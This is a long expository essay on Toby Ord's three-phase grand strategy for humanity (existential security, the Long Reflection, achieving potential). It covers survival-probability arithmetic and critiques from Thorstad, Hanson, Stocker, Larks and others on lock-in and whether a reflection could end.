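# Toby Ord's grand strategy for humanity: existential security, the Long Reflection and humanity's potential

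## What is the strategy, and what would count as being safe?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement. He wrote *The Precipice* (2020) while working at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Much of the book is about particular dangers, including asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. But Ord also sketched a plan for the very long run, which he called a grand strategy for humanity. Ord's strategy has three phases. In his view, humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent ruin is low and stays low. It should then undertake the Long Reflection, an extended effort to work out which future is best. It should start to achieve its potential only after that.

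Ord bases his strategy on the view that technology has multiplied humanity's power while its wisdom, as he writes in the book's opening pages, "has grown only falteringly, if at all". The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called the resulting period a time of perils. Ord calls it the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic bomb, when humanity's threats to itself began to exceed those from nature. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because a species that runs risks this large either reduces them or succumbs to them. He thinks people need to handle advanced technology with more foresight, coordination and patience, rather than give it up.

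Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about 1 in 6. In a 2019 talk that previewed the book, he said the fossil record suggests that all natural risks together come to at most about 1 in 10,000 per century. He judged existing human-made risks to be about 30 times larger, or 0.3%, and emerging ones about 50 times larger again, or 15%. Engineered pandemics, AI and dangers nobody has yet thought of make up most of the total.

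These are one person's judgements, and Ord said he did not expect every reader to reach the same numbers from his evidence. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. None of his figures had moved far. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, so 1 in 6 is best read as a rough magnitude. That magnitude still matters to the diagnosis. Ord concedes that if the true figure were 1% per century, the Precipice could go on for a very long time.

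### Catastrophe, potential and lock-in

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes both definitions, along with Ord's clarification that he does not use "humanity" to exclude animals, the environment or any successors to *Homo sapiens*.

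The definitions depend on what Ord means by "potential". In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), he explains that he means the set of all futures humanity could ever create, and the value of the best ones within reach. Potential in this sense can only shrink. In everyday speech, a country gains potential when it builds its first factories, but in Ord's sense the factories add nothing, because futures with factories were always in the set.

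Humanity's potential shrinks through lock-in, an event or action that fixes important features of the future so that later generations cannot change them. Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice*, "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes fixed. Extinction locks in a world without humans, and an unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives, but in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord's example is a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world and can sustain itself indefinitely.

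These outcomes are all permanent. A plague that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a bloodless takeover by a regime that nobody could ever remove would. Safety therefore requires more than preventing extinction. The safeguards themselves also need watching, because a very powerful one might make a bad outcome permanent.

There is a technical dispute about whether "potential" is the right thing to measure. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. These would differ under a world dictatorship with a single escape route that had a one-in-a-billion chance of working. The best future would still be reachable, so on a literal reading humanity would have kept its potential, but nearly all the expected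 value would be gone. Most people would want to call that a catastrophe, and the survival calculations below assume that they can.

### Why safety comes first

Ord puts existential security before the Long Reflection mainly because an existential catastrophe would remove the options that the reflection is supposed to compare, whereas postponing the reflection leaves those options to later generations. In the interview recorded by Wiblin and colleagues, he said that only the present generation can secure the future, while later ones can work out what an optimal world would look like. In the 2019 talk he added that it would not hurt to begin reflecting now, but that this is not the most urgent task. Achieving humanity's potential comes last because an irreversible step toward the wrong future could itself be an existential catastrophe. The plan assumes that nothing forces the big choices early,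 an assumption that advanced AI puts in doubt.

The first phase has two strands, which Ord calls preserving and protecting humanity's potential. Preserving it means getting through the dangers of the next few decades, for instance by lowering the chance of nuclear war. Protecting it means building lasting safeguards, so that society is already equipped to manage or avoid new dangers when they arise. In a short essay for *A New Uncertainty Complex* (2022), a chapter of the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Report, Ord compared the first task to putting out fires and the second to setting up fire brigades and fire-safety codes. The two can proceed in parallel. In 2024 he thought humanity was still mainly putting out fires.

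In the UNDP essay, Ord also describes what an institution for the second task would need. It would have to be at the forefront of forecasting to see risks early enough to avoid them. It would need the trust of the public and of elites in many countries, and Ord suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change how to build that trust. It would have to coordinate states even though the burdens of avoiding a risk fall on them unevenly. States would have to give up some sovereignty and stay committed for generations. Ord admits that the support for this does not exist today. As evidence that it could last once won, he cites national constitutions that have bound governments for hundreds of years while allowing amendments.

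Ord says that existential security would not guarantee freedom, health or prosperity. People in an existentially secure world could still be poor and badly governed, as long as their descendants could put things right.

### The arithmetic of survival

How low does the risk have to be? Let r₁ be the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first century, r₂ the chance in the second century given that humanity gets that far, and so on. The chance of coming through n centuries is then the product

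(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

If humanity got the risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would still not have existential security, though Ord calls this an excellent start and it would be a huge improvement on 1 in 6. With a constant risk r per century, the average time to catastrophe is 1/r centuries, which here is 100. That is only 5% of the roughly 2,000 centuries *Homo sapiens* has already lasted. The chance of lasting 1,000 centuries would be about 1 in 23,000.

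Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. Ord calculates that the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90.46%. It is this high because the risks, though infinitely many, add up to only 10% (1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 1% ÷ 0.1). The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed that sum, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe must be at least 90%. The exact figure is slightly higher because the sum counts each century's risk in full, even though humanity faces a later century's risk only if it has survived the earlier ones.

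More generally, a risk that starts at r and falls by a fraction d each century adds up to r/d, so the starting level matters as much as the rate of decline. The table shows the chance of survival under several schedules.

| Risk per century | After 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | With no time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 6, constant | 16% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 6, falling by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
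| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in a million, constant | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0 |

If existential risk declined steadily from Ord's estimate of today's level, humanity would have a 17% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He therefore wants a steep cut in risk this century, followed by a gradual decline. The first phase needs both of its strands because work on immediate dangers makes the steep cut, while lasting safeguards bring about the later decline.

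No factor in the product is greater than 1, so a dangerous century permanently lowers the chance of a long future. One century at 1 in 6, followed by the schedule that starts at 1%, gives about 75% instead of 90%. Three such centuries give 52%. Ord therefore describes humanity's survival probability as a nonrenewable resource, and proposes a strict risk budget for all of future time, which each generation should use sparingly. Estimates of the risk can still improve. Ord notes in *The Precipice Revisited* that climate scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon, which lowers the estimated risk of extreme outcomes. This means the danger was smaller all along, not that humanity regained a chance of survival it had lost.

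A risk budget limits the total risk without requiring it to be zero. Ord thinks that zero risk is impossible and that trying to reach it might do harm.

Ord writes as though the total risk can stay small only if the annual risk keeps falling. Michael Aird, a researcher who has published a series of commentaries on the book, pointed out that this is too strong. The stars will not burn forever, so humanity needs to survive only for a finite time, and a constant annual risk is acceptable if it is tiny. In Aird's example, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

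Falling risk is also not enough, because it can fall too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1/101 in the first century, 1/102 in the second, 1/103 in the third, and so on. The chance of survival is then 50% after 100 centuries and 10% after 900, and it tends to zero. A civilization is safe only if the risk remaining across all future centuries adds up to something small.

### Can the risk be made to fall and stay low?

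Ord gives two reasons to expect that the risk can keep falling without each generation working harder than the one before, as it would have to if each century's dangers were unrelated to the last century's. First, some measures lower the risk in many centuries at once, such as a better understanding of existential risk, a more patient and prudent culture, and institutions that outlive their founders. A constant effort could then produce a declining risk. Second, the stock of new man-made dangers may be limited. If technology eventually reaches a ceiling, later centuries will stop adding new threats.

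He also argues from history that people will make the effort. Environmentalism and animal welfare were marginal to ordinary morality until the twentieth century and became central to it within about a generation. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, replied that these examples worried her more than they reassured her, because factory farming and climate change had both kept getting worse while concern about them grew. Ord answered that some countries had made real progress, citing the collapse of coal use in Britain, but he granted that moral arguments can win wide acceptance and still fail to determine what humanity does.

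The philosopher David Thorstad makes a stronger challenge in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but his argument applies directly to existential security. He models a dangerous period with a 20% risk per century, followed by a safer one with a constant lower risk, and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the cut is worth about 16 centuries of human life at their present value. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century. Its value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low, and these two conditions matter more when the present risk is higher.

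Thorstad thinks Ord gives weak reasons for expecting them. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire civilizational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, but says little about why it would or how much each would help. With more unity, for example, a government that looks after 5% of the world's people might come to look after everyone. Existential risk would then become at most twenty times more important to it, and Thorstad thinks the required change is orders of magnitude larger. He also notes that safety measures can create new risks. Technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord himself is wary of developing it for that reason.

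The objection seems right about the evidence. A few constitutions have lasted for centuries, but that is weak evidence that safeguards can work, or keep being replaced by others that work, for thousands of centuries. This weakens a forecast that the strategy will succeed more than it weakens the case for the strategy. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview with Koehler, suggested why, and Ord gave a numerical example. In it, three worlds are equally likely, with risks per century of 50%, 2% and 1 in a million. Humanity lasts on average about 2 centuries in the first, 50 in the second and a million in the third, so nearly all of the expected future lies in the world where lasting safety is attainable. Someone who cares about that future has reason to act as if the third world were real, even though the odds are two to one against it. Ord said that this could well be right, though it is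 not a central argument of his book.

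## What is the Long Reflection for, and can the choice of a future wait?

A civilization that achieved existential security would still have to decide what to do with it. Two years before *The Precipice* came out, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, argued for making that decision slowly. He called the idea the long reflection in a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

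MacAskill started from moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral views are correct. When facts are uncertain, sensible people consider both how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. They wouldn't drink a beer that had a 99% chance of being delicious and a 1% chance of being poisoned. In ethics, MacAskill said, people often pick a favourite theory, like football fans, and act as if it were certainly right. History suggests that this is rash, since Aristotle thought hard about how to live and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as appalling, so MacAskill wanted humanity to learn more about morality, and keep its choices open, before doing anything permanent.

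The stakes grow with technology because moral theories that mostly agree about how to treat people now can disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) gives an example from population ethics. On one theory, the value of a population is its total welfare. On another, each life adds its welfare minus some threshold, so lives below the threshold lower the total. If a trillion minds each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, the population is worth plus one trillion on the first theory and minus one trillion on the second.

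### From 10,000 years to "centuries (or more)"

In MacAskill's first description, humanity has cut the risk of extinction to almost zero and knows far more than it does now. It then spends tens of thousands of years without settling the stars or building civilization in any one direction. Perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. MacAskill compared this with the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, the same share as about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

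He hoped that people with very different values could all support such a period. It would begin with things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. It might end in a compromise, with part of civilization pursuing art and other familiar goods and another part pursuing pure bliss.

MacAskill raised the figure to perhaps a million years in the September 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. He also considered the shortcut of giving each living person an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and letting them trade. He expected a fairly good outcome, but worried that if some moral view is correct, many of the owners would miss it. He thought it very unlikely that billions of people would coordinate carefully enough to do either, though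 he hoped to improve the odds.

The next year the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that MacAskill helped to set up, listed the idea among its research questions. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and colleagues (2019) suggested a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and asked whether humanity's situation warrants one and, if so, how to carry it out. Michael Aird, who posts as MichaelA (2020), reproduced the passage in *Quotes about the long reflection* and found very little other public writing on the idea. The proposed length also varied, and the writer Wei Dai had spoken of "thousands or millions of years", according to *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

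Ord's Long Reflection is shorter and requires much less of people. He guesses that humanity should reflect for "centuries (or more)" before making any major irreversible change, while life and progress continue in most areas. His model is the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for several centuries and across many fields. He would allow longer for the most distant projects, such as settling other galaxies, since the journeys alone would take millions of years.

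Taking part would be voluntary. Ord told Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that many people might have other projects to pursue, and that anyone who wished could join a public conversation. He suggested they might discuss how to govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or change in different directions over millions of years, and whether separate civilizations would need a constitution to stop them from going to war.

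The ultimate aim of the Long Reflection is to work out which future is best, but Ord does not ask humanity to wait for a final answer. Before each bold and potentially irreversible step, people need only be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at". So the pause applies to particular actions and has no fixed end date. Presumably people could begin a reversible experiment at once, but would need a great deal of agreement before launching ships to other galaxies.

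| Version | Length | What has to wait | Who reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill in Wiblin and Harris | 10,000 years or more | Settling the stars, or building civilization in one direction | Perhaps 10 billion people |
| MacAskill in Future of Life Institute | Perhaps a million years | Choices that would close off options | Humans, with help from AI |
| Greaves and colleagues | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Irreversible decisions of immense importance | Human civilization |
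| Ord | Centuries or more | Steps that could lock in much of the future | Anyone who wishes |

Ord sets a high standard for the conversation. When Koehler asked whether it would end up looking like politics, he agreed that political debate today is very poor. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to hold power. If some disagreements can't be resolved, perhaps because no moral theory is the correct one, he would settle for the best achievable compromise. He is somewhat reassured that people already discuss ideal futures without fighting over them, though they may start fighting once they realize that they could put their conclusions into practice.

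### Preserving options

Ord proposes that until humanity has decided on its future, its guiding principle should be to preserve its options, or minimize lock-in.

The principle needs a qualification, because keeping some options open, such as humanity deliberately ending itself, puts all the others at risk. In an endnote that Aird quotes, Ord calls the idea of locking in only the minimization of lock-in elegant and reasonable, but thinks a softer rule would probably be better. Humanity could delay its ability to take the most dangerous options, or require a large supermajority for them, as many constitutions do for amendments. This would make it harder to go extinct by accident, while allowing for the unlikely possibility that later generations find good reasons to choose extinction.

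The same tension affects existential security, because a permanent commitment to avoid catastrophe is itself a small lock-in. Ord thinks it may be worth accepting because it prevents much larger ones, but he again suggests a softer commitment, one that is very difficult to overturn but not strictly permanent. This leaves open who would enforce such rules, and critics such as the economist Robin Hanson see great danger in enforcement.

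### What the third phase contains

Ord describes humanity's potential in terms of duration, scale and quality. In an April 2020 interview about *The Precipice*, he gave several benchmarks for how long humanity could last. A typical species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. The horseshoe crab has lasted some 450 million years. The Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 500 million to a billion years, and perhaps for 7 billion if people shaded it a little more as the sun brightened. A civilization that could cross about seven light years at a time could spread through the whole galaxy, where some stars will still be burning in 10 trillion years.

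The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, and there are billions of galaxies beyond it. Ord points out that the best moments in people's lives are far better than ordinary ones, which suggests how much the quality of everyday life could improve.

Ord does not say what humanity should do with all this. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he wanted to show how much scope humanity has, and that he avoided radical visions partly because they repel people. As a lower bound, he describes a world with better art, happier lives, richer friendships and fewer untimely deaths. The future need not be shockingly alien, and later generations can choose to transform humanity if that would be better still.

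The third phase could fail without any catastrophe. Humanity might keep its options open for millions of years and never take a good one. Ord would call this a failure to achieve its potential, but not an existential catastrophe, because people could have changed course at any time. Wiblin thought humanity was almost as likely to survive and then settle for something far short of the best as to suffer a catastrophe. Ord's plan relies mostly on the Long Reflection to prevent this.

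Some critics doubt that the choice of future is really open. Émile Torres argues that longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a major moral priority, presupposes space settlement and transhumanism, the use of technology to transform human nature. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield grants that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term existential risk, considers such a future desirable. But Ord defines existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, and leaves how to use that potential to the Long Reflection. Belfield says that if people then decided never to leave the Earth or become posthuman, longtermists would not necessarily see this as destroying humanity's potential.

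That seems right about the structure of the plan, with some reservations. Belfield says proponents would hold off on enhancement and substantial space settlement until the reflection is complete, which is stricter than Ord's own rule. A decision to stay on Earth would be harmless in Ord's terms only if later generations could revisit it. If they could not, and the best futures lay beyond Earth, the decision would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Ord's illustrations also lean towards expansion, and The New York Review of Books singles out "colonizing entire galaxies" in its summary of his strategy.

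### What waiting costs

If expansion might turn out to be the best choice, then delay has a price. The universe is expanding, and each year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. In *The Precipice* Ord considers whether this calls for "a grand strategy of haste". He thinks not, because the loss is only about one part in five billion per year. For a reflection of 10,000 years, that comes to

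10,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.000002, or 0.0002%.

Even a million years would cost only 0.02%.

Existential risk during the wait can cause a far greater expected loss than receding galaxies. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries, so the expected loss is about 63%, more than 300,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. Even a risk of one in a million per century would mean an expected loss of about 0.01%, fifty times the loss from receding galaxies. The two losses are equal only when the risk is about 1 in 50 million per century. Security therefore comes first, because a civilization can expect to lose little from a long wait only if it is already very safe.

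Ord's version and MacAskill's also differ in this comparison. At a risk of 1% per century, a reflection of three centuries would carry a total risk of about 3%, so it would be worthwhile if it made the future just over 3% more valuable. A reflection of 10,000 years would have to make the future 2.7 times as valuable. The longer version therefore needs much greater safety to be worthwhile.

These figures count all the risk during the reflection against it, but humanity might face the same risk anyway. Only the extra risk from waiting should count. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* suggested reflecting and expanding into space at the same time, since humanity might die out while it deliberated. That would help if settlements on other worlds made humanity safer, but it would also mean taking some of the irreversible steps that the reflection is supposed to inform.

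The calculation depends on other assumptions too. It treats the value of the future as proportional to the resources within reach, so it means little to someone who thinks one flourishing planet is enough. It leaves out the energy from stars that goes unused in the meantime. It also holds the risk constant. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the loss over 10,000 years would be under 10%.

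Most importantly, the sum gives almost no weight to people alive now. They gain nothing from a galaxy that stays reachable for another million years. If the wait held back medicine or prolonged poverty, they would suffer greatly, but this would barely change a total taken over all future time. Ord's version limits this harm by letting ordinary progress continue. It might not remove the harm, because a treatment that permanently altered human biology could be the kind of step that has to wait.

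### Can ethics wait?

Ord writes that humanity must first get itself to safety and that "The rest can wait." A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees, because some philosophical questions affect which risks to reduce and how much effort to spend on them, so people need answers now. One is how to estimate the chance of something unprecedented. A more sceptical method might lower Ord's estimate from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000. Another is how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Maximizing expected value can require someone to give up the certainty of saving 100 lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving humanity's entire potential, and many people would refuse.

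The reviewer's most troubling cases come from ethics. Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, on which it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. Someone who holds this view might prefer a peaceful extinction to a long future in which some people suffer, however many others flourish, but would still think a permanent dystopia terrible. They would therefore rank the risks differently from Ord and worry especially about AI, where the reviewer thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the danger.

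Ord's main reply appeals to option value, the value of keeping choices open until more is known. Even someone fairly confident in the asymmetry could be wrong, and extinction would then mean losing a wonderful future. If humanity survives and later becomes sure that the asymmetry is correct, it can still bring itself to a peaceful end. The reviewer answers that survival can also close off options, because humanity might survive into a dystopia it could not escape, even through extinction.

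Lukas Gloor had made a related objection in a 2018 article, which Aird quotes at length, about value systems that prioritize preventing bad outcomes. The option value argument assumes that the people who inherit the future will be thoughtful and willing to change course. But if such people are in charge, they will already have averted most of the worst outcomes. If there is a 20% chance that they will be in charge, the option to stop is useful in only a fifth of possible futures, which are also the ones least likely to contain terrible suffering. It doesn't help in the other four-fifths, where events run out of control or the wrong people hold power.

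Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because later generations will know more and may find considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Option value matters a good deal to someone who finds it fairly plausible that a very good future would be enormously valuable. But Gloor denies that a small credence in such views, even one approaching 20%, is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

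These objections weaken a strategy aimed only at survival more than they weaken Ord's, because existential security also requires a low risk of unrecoverable dystopia. But to reach existential security, people have to divide their efforts between preventing extinction and preventing dystopia, and the right division depends on the moral questions in dispute. So although the choice of the best future can probably wait, people have to judge which catastrophes are worst before then. Ord allows for this in another endnote, where he says that some ethical questions may be even more urgent than existential security and that people should look for them at the same time.

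The reflection might also never begin. In the September 2018 interview, MacAskill said he was most worried that people would never seriously ask what they ought to do with the future, because so many assume that morality is only a matter of what people want. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests encouraging a culture of rigorous debate now, since true ideas are more likely to spread in such a culture.

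## Could a Long Reflection be carried out without causing lock-in?

The opposite worry is that a reflection, once begun, would never end. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He took Ord and MacAskill to be proposing that humanity cut its risk of extinction, then stop irreversible change while it talked for a very long time, and act again only after reaching a strong consensus. His argument runs as follows:

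1. Small local choices are often correlated, across people and over time. Within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that undoing them would be enormously expensive, even where it is possible in principle. Such changes are common.
2. To prevent them for centuries, the world would need much stronger and more intrusive coordination than it needs to prevent a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks this would deserve the name "world government".
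3. People living under such a government would get used to it. Many would come to see a static society devoted to discussing values as proper, or even ideal.
4. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group that liked it could veto the end, and it might last forever.

The spread of the car illustrates correlated choices, though the example is not Hanson's. Millions of people bought cars, and shops, employers and builders moved to suit drivers. Nobody decided to rebuild cities around driving, but most cities would now have to rebuild again to undo the change.

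Ord does not want a world government of this kind. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord warns that a world with a single point of control could increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could reach existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. So he and Hanson largely disagree about how much a reflection would have to forbid.

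### What people would have to stop doing

Hanson's description fits MacAskill's early version of the Long Reflection better than Ord's, in which life and progress continue in most areas. In 2020 a reader asked Michael Aird how anyone could stop people from taking irreversible steps on their own without a totalitarian world government. Aird, posting as MichaelA, replied that only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes would have to wait. He doubted that anyone had a detailed plan for preventing such actions, but he thought a civilization that had reached existential security would be more likely to have one, because it would have needed decent answers to similar problems to avoid catastrophe.

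Preventing catastrophes may be easier, though, because hardly anyone wants an engineered pandemic, while many people would want a treatment that stopped ageing. One reader of Hanson's post imagined a world that funded Alzheimer's research but banned anything that extended life beyond 120 years, and kept the ban for millennia while humanity decided whether it wanted an ageless society. The reader thought this was unrealistic, but was more hopeful about delaying technologies that are very expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit. Settling other galaxies is probably one of these.

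Another reader suggested drawing the line at changes that are irreversible even in principle. A reflection could then allow many changes that would be very hard to undo, provided people kept seeking the truth about where to go in the long run. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on how much cost and coordination a reversal would take, and that with enough of both, it is not clear that any choice is irreversible, apart from total extinction.

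That seems nearly right. On the reader's test, even Ord's self-sustaining world dictatorship might count as reversible, since its subjects could overthrow it if enough of them acted together. Extinction is a clear exception, and there is at least one other. Because the universe is expanding, a fast enough probe sent towards a distant galaxy will eventually be beyond the reach of anything sent after it. But a rule that banned only such launches would permit almost everything else Ord wants people to think about first, including radical changes to human biology.

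A rule can rest on a difference of degree, as speed limits do even though there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. Ord's test is whether an action could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of the future, but Hanson starts from changes in which no single action locks in anything. Governments would need something like the powers Hanson fears to extend the rule to gradual change, but if they didn't extend it, such change might settle part of the future while people were still discussing it.

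The replies don't answer this part of Hanson's objection. How serious it is depends on the change. Cars transformed cities but, as far as anyone can tell, didn't rule out any of the best futures. Changes in people's values are more worrying because they affect the judgement of the people doing the reflecting.

### The alternative to reflecting

Some defenders of the Long Reflection answer that lock-in could also happen without one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several things that could become locked in after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) arrives. They include a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space.

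Competition could also lock in a future without anyone deciding to. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

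Assadi suggests that something similar could happen in space. Settlers who used their resources only to reproduce and claim more territory might gradually displace everyone who wanted resources for anything else. If people later found a way to stop competing and choose their future, competition would already have shaped the values guiding their choice.

Hanson is less troubled by this prospect than most. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of emulated human brains, which some readers consider a dystopia. Hanson wrote that this future contains much that he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he would prefer even an unconstrained version of it to an eternal long reflection. He also doubted that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve it. So the dispute is partly about values. But Hanson was comparing this future with a reflection that never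 ends, so his preference does not settle whether one lasting a few centuries would be worthwhile.

### Getting out again

Several readers argued that a long pause is possible, pointing out that human societies changed very little for most of history and that many people today support political movements that resist change. Hanson fears that people would grow so attached to a static world that they would never leave it. The same evidence makes this more plausible, since people who adapt easily to such a world may have little wish to leave.

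MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a related danger he calls lock-in escape velocity, in which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one. His example starts with the leaders of a single world government who have entrenched their power for a time. Presumably, leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for fifty. A temporary regime might therefore become permanent even if its founders meant it to end.

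The voting rule matters too. If the supermajority that Ord suggests were two-thirds, just over a third of voters could block a step indefinitely. If a restriction instead expired after a fixed term unless two-thirds voted to renew it, the same minority could end the restriction. But everyone would then know when the race for space could begin, and could prepare for it in the meantime.

A minority veto would block less under Ord's version than under the regime Hanson describes, because people would decide on each irreversible step separately. A minority that blocked the settlement of other galaxies could not also block changes in medicine or trade. But the block on settlement might still last forever, and people raised a similar worry in 2026 when they argued about pausing AI development.

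### Deciding before reflecting

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already questioned whether humanity could reach existential security without making decisions it was meant to leave for the Long Reflection. He thought eliminating existential risk would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power. Setting one up would be about as momentous and irreversible as a decision can be. The wiki entry *Long reflection* extends the objection to decisions about space colonization and cognitive enhancement. It suggests that trade-offs between safety and keeping options open are so pervasive that it may not make sense to treat the two as separate stages.

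Stocker also thought a reflection of 10,000 years would require authoritarian institutions, because many people would have to give up short-term gains. He asked why a society that managed to spend 10,000 years on a collective philosophy project would ever want to stop.

Ord saw part of the circularity himself, so he suggested a commitment to safety that is very hard but not impossible to overturn. He offers constitutions as a model in an endnote that MichaelA quotes.

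This is a good answer for the commitment but a less convincing one for the institutions that enforce it. People can amend a national constitution because courts, officials and armies will usually obey the amended version. A world body that controlled all armed force could ignore an amendment abolishing it. Ord's remedy would therefore work only if those who enforced the safeguards could not also block changes to them, which is one more reason to prefer his bare minimum of binding constraints.

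Many early safety measures involve no such choice. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he favoured screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, and more openness about accidents in the highest-security laboratories. A later parliament could repeal either measure. So the circularity is probably a matter of degree, and becomes serious only if humanity cannot become safe through measures it could later withdraw. Stocker assumes it can't and Ord hopes it can, but neither has shown which is true.

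*steven0461's Shortform Feed*, by a pseudonymous commentator, argues that whoever protected a reflection would have to shut out influences that corrupt people's values while letting in those that improve them. The commentator guesses that anyone who could tell these apart would already understand human values well enough to take large shortcuts to the answer, making it mostly unnecessary to hold the reflection in real life.

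This argument is weaker than it seems, because a country can protect free speech and ban the bribing of judges without knowing which opinions or verdicts are correct. Rules like these exclude some of the worst influences fairly well, and Ord's version of the Long Reflection may not need much more. It would still raise hard cases, such as whether to allow drugs that make people more trusting, and someone would have to decide them before the philosophy was finished.

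### Would the reflection find anything out?

Even a reflection that stayed open might reach bad conclusions. Larks, a pseudonymous writer on effective altruism, argued in 2022 that people reason well partly because they suffer for it when they don't. Foolish ideas make a tribe hunt badly or a firm lose money. In universities, by contrast, careers depend mainly on the opinion of colleagues, and Larks thought that ideas there had drifted further from the truth as a result. A world without war, growth or expansion would have fewer practical checks on bad ideas. Ideas would spread because they were enjoyable, or because believing them made a person look good.

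Larks also expected discussion to become more dishonest if growth stopped. People could then get richer only at someone else's expense, so they would put more effort into political manoeuvring. Much of their moral argument would be propaganda claiming that they deserved a larger share.

MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, proposes migration as a way to compare societies that does not depend on conquest or growth. If people can move fairly freely between societies, their choices are some evidence of which are better. But MacAskill also considers limiting the population of any single country so that it could not dominate the rest. Larks pointed out that a country at the limit would have to turn people away, however much they preferred it, so migration would stop providing this evidence. A society could also look attractive because it was good at extracting resources from its neighbours.

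Larks chose to test a harsh version and granted that MacAskill does not clearly rule out economic growth. The argument is much weaker against Ord's version, in which science and commerce continue. The historical evidence is also thin. Larks cites Japan's centuries of near-isolation, which, to Larks's knowledge, produced no great advance, but that is only one case. And competition is a poor guide to what is good, as the spread of farming suggests. Larks's more careful claim, that engineering and business train people in habits of clear thinking they can apply to ethics, is plausible and gives a reason to let practical work and reflection go on together.

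One reader raised the concern that people might form different moral commitments in a world that had already dealt with its worst problems, because they often form their deepest ones in response to urgent suffering. A safe world would therefore not be a neutral place to study ethics, though it is hard to say whether the resulting commitments would be better or worse.

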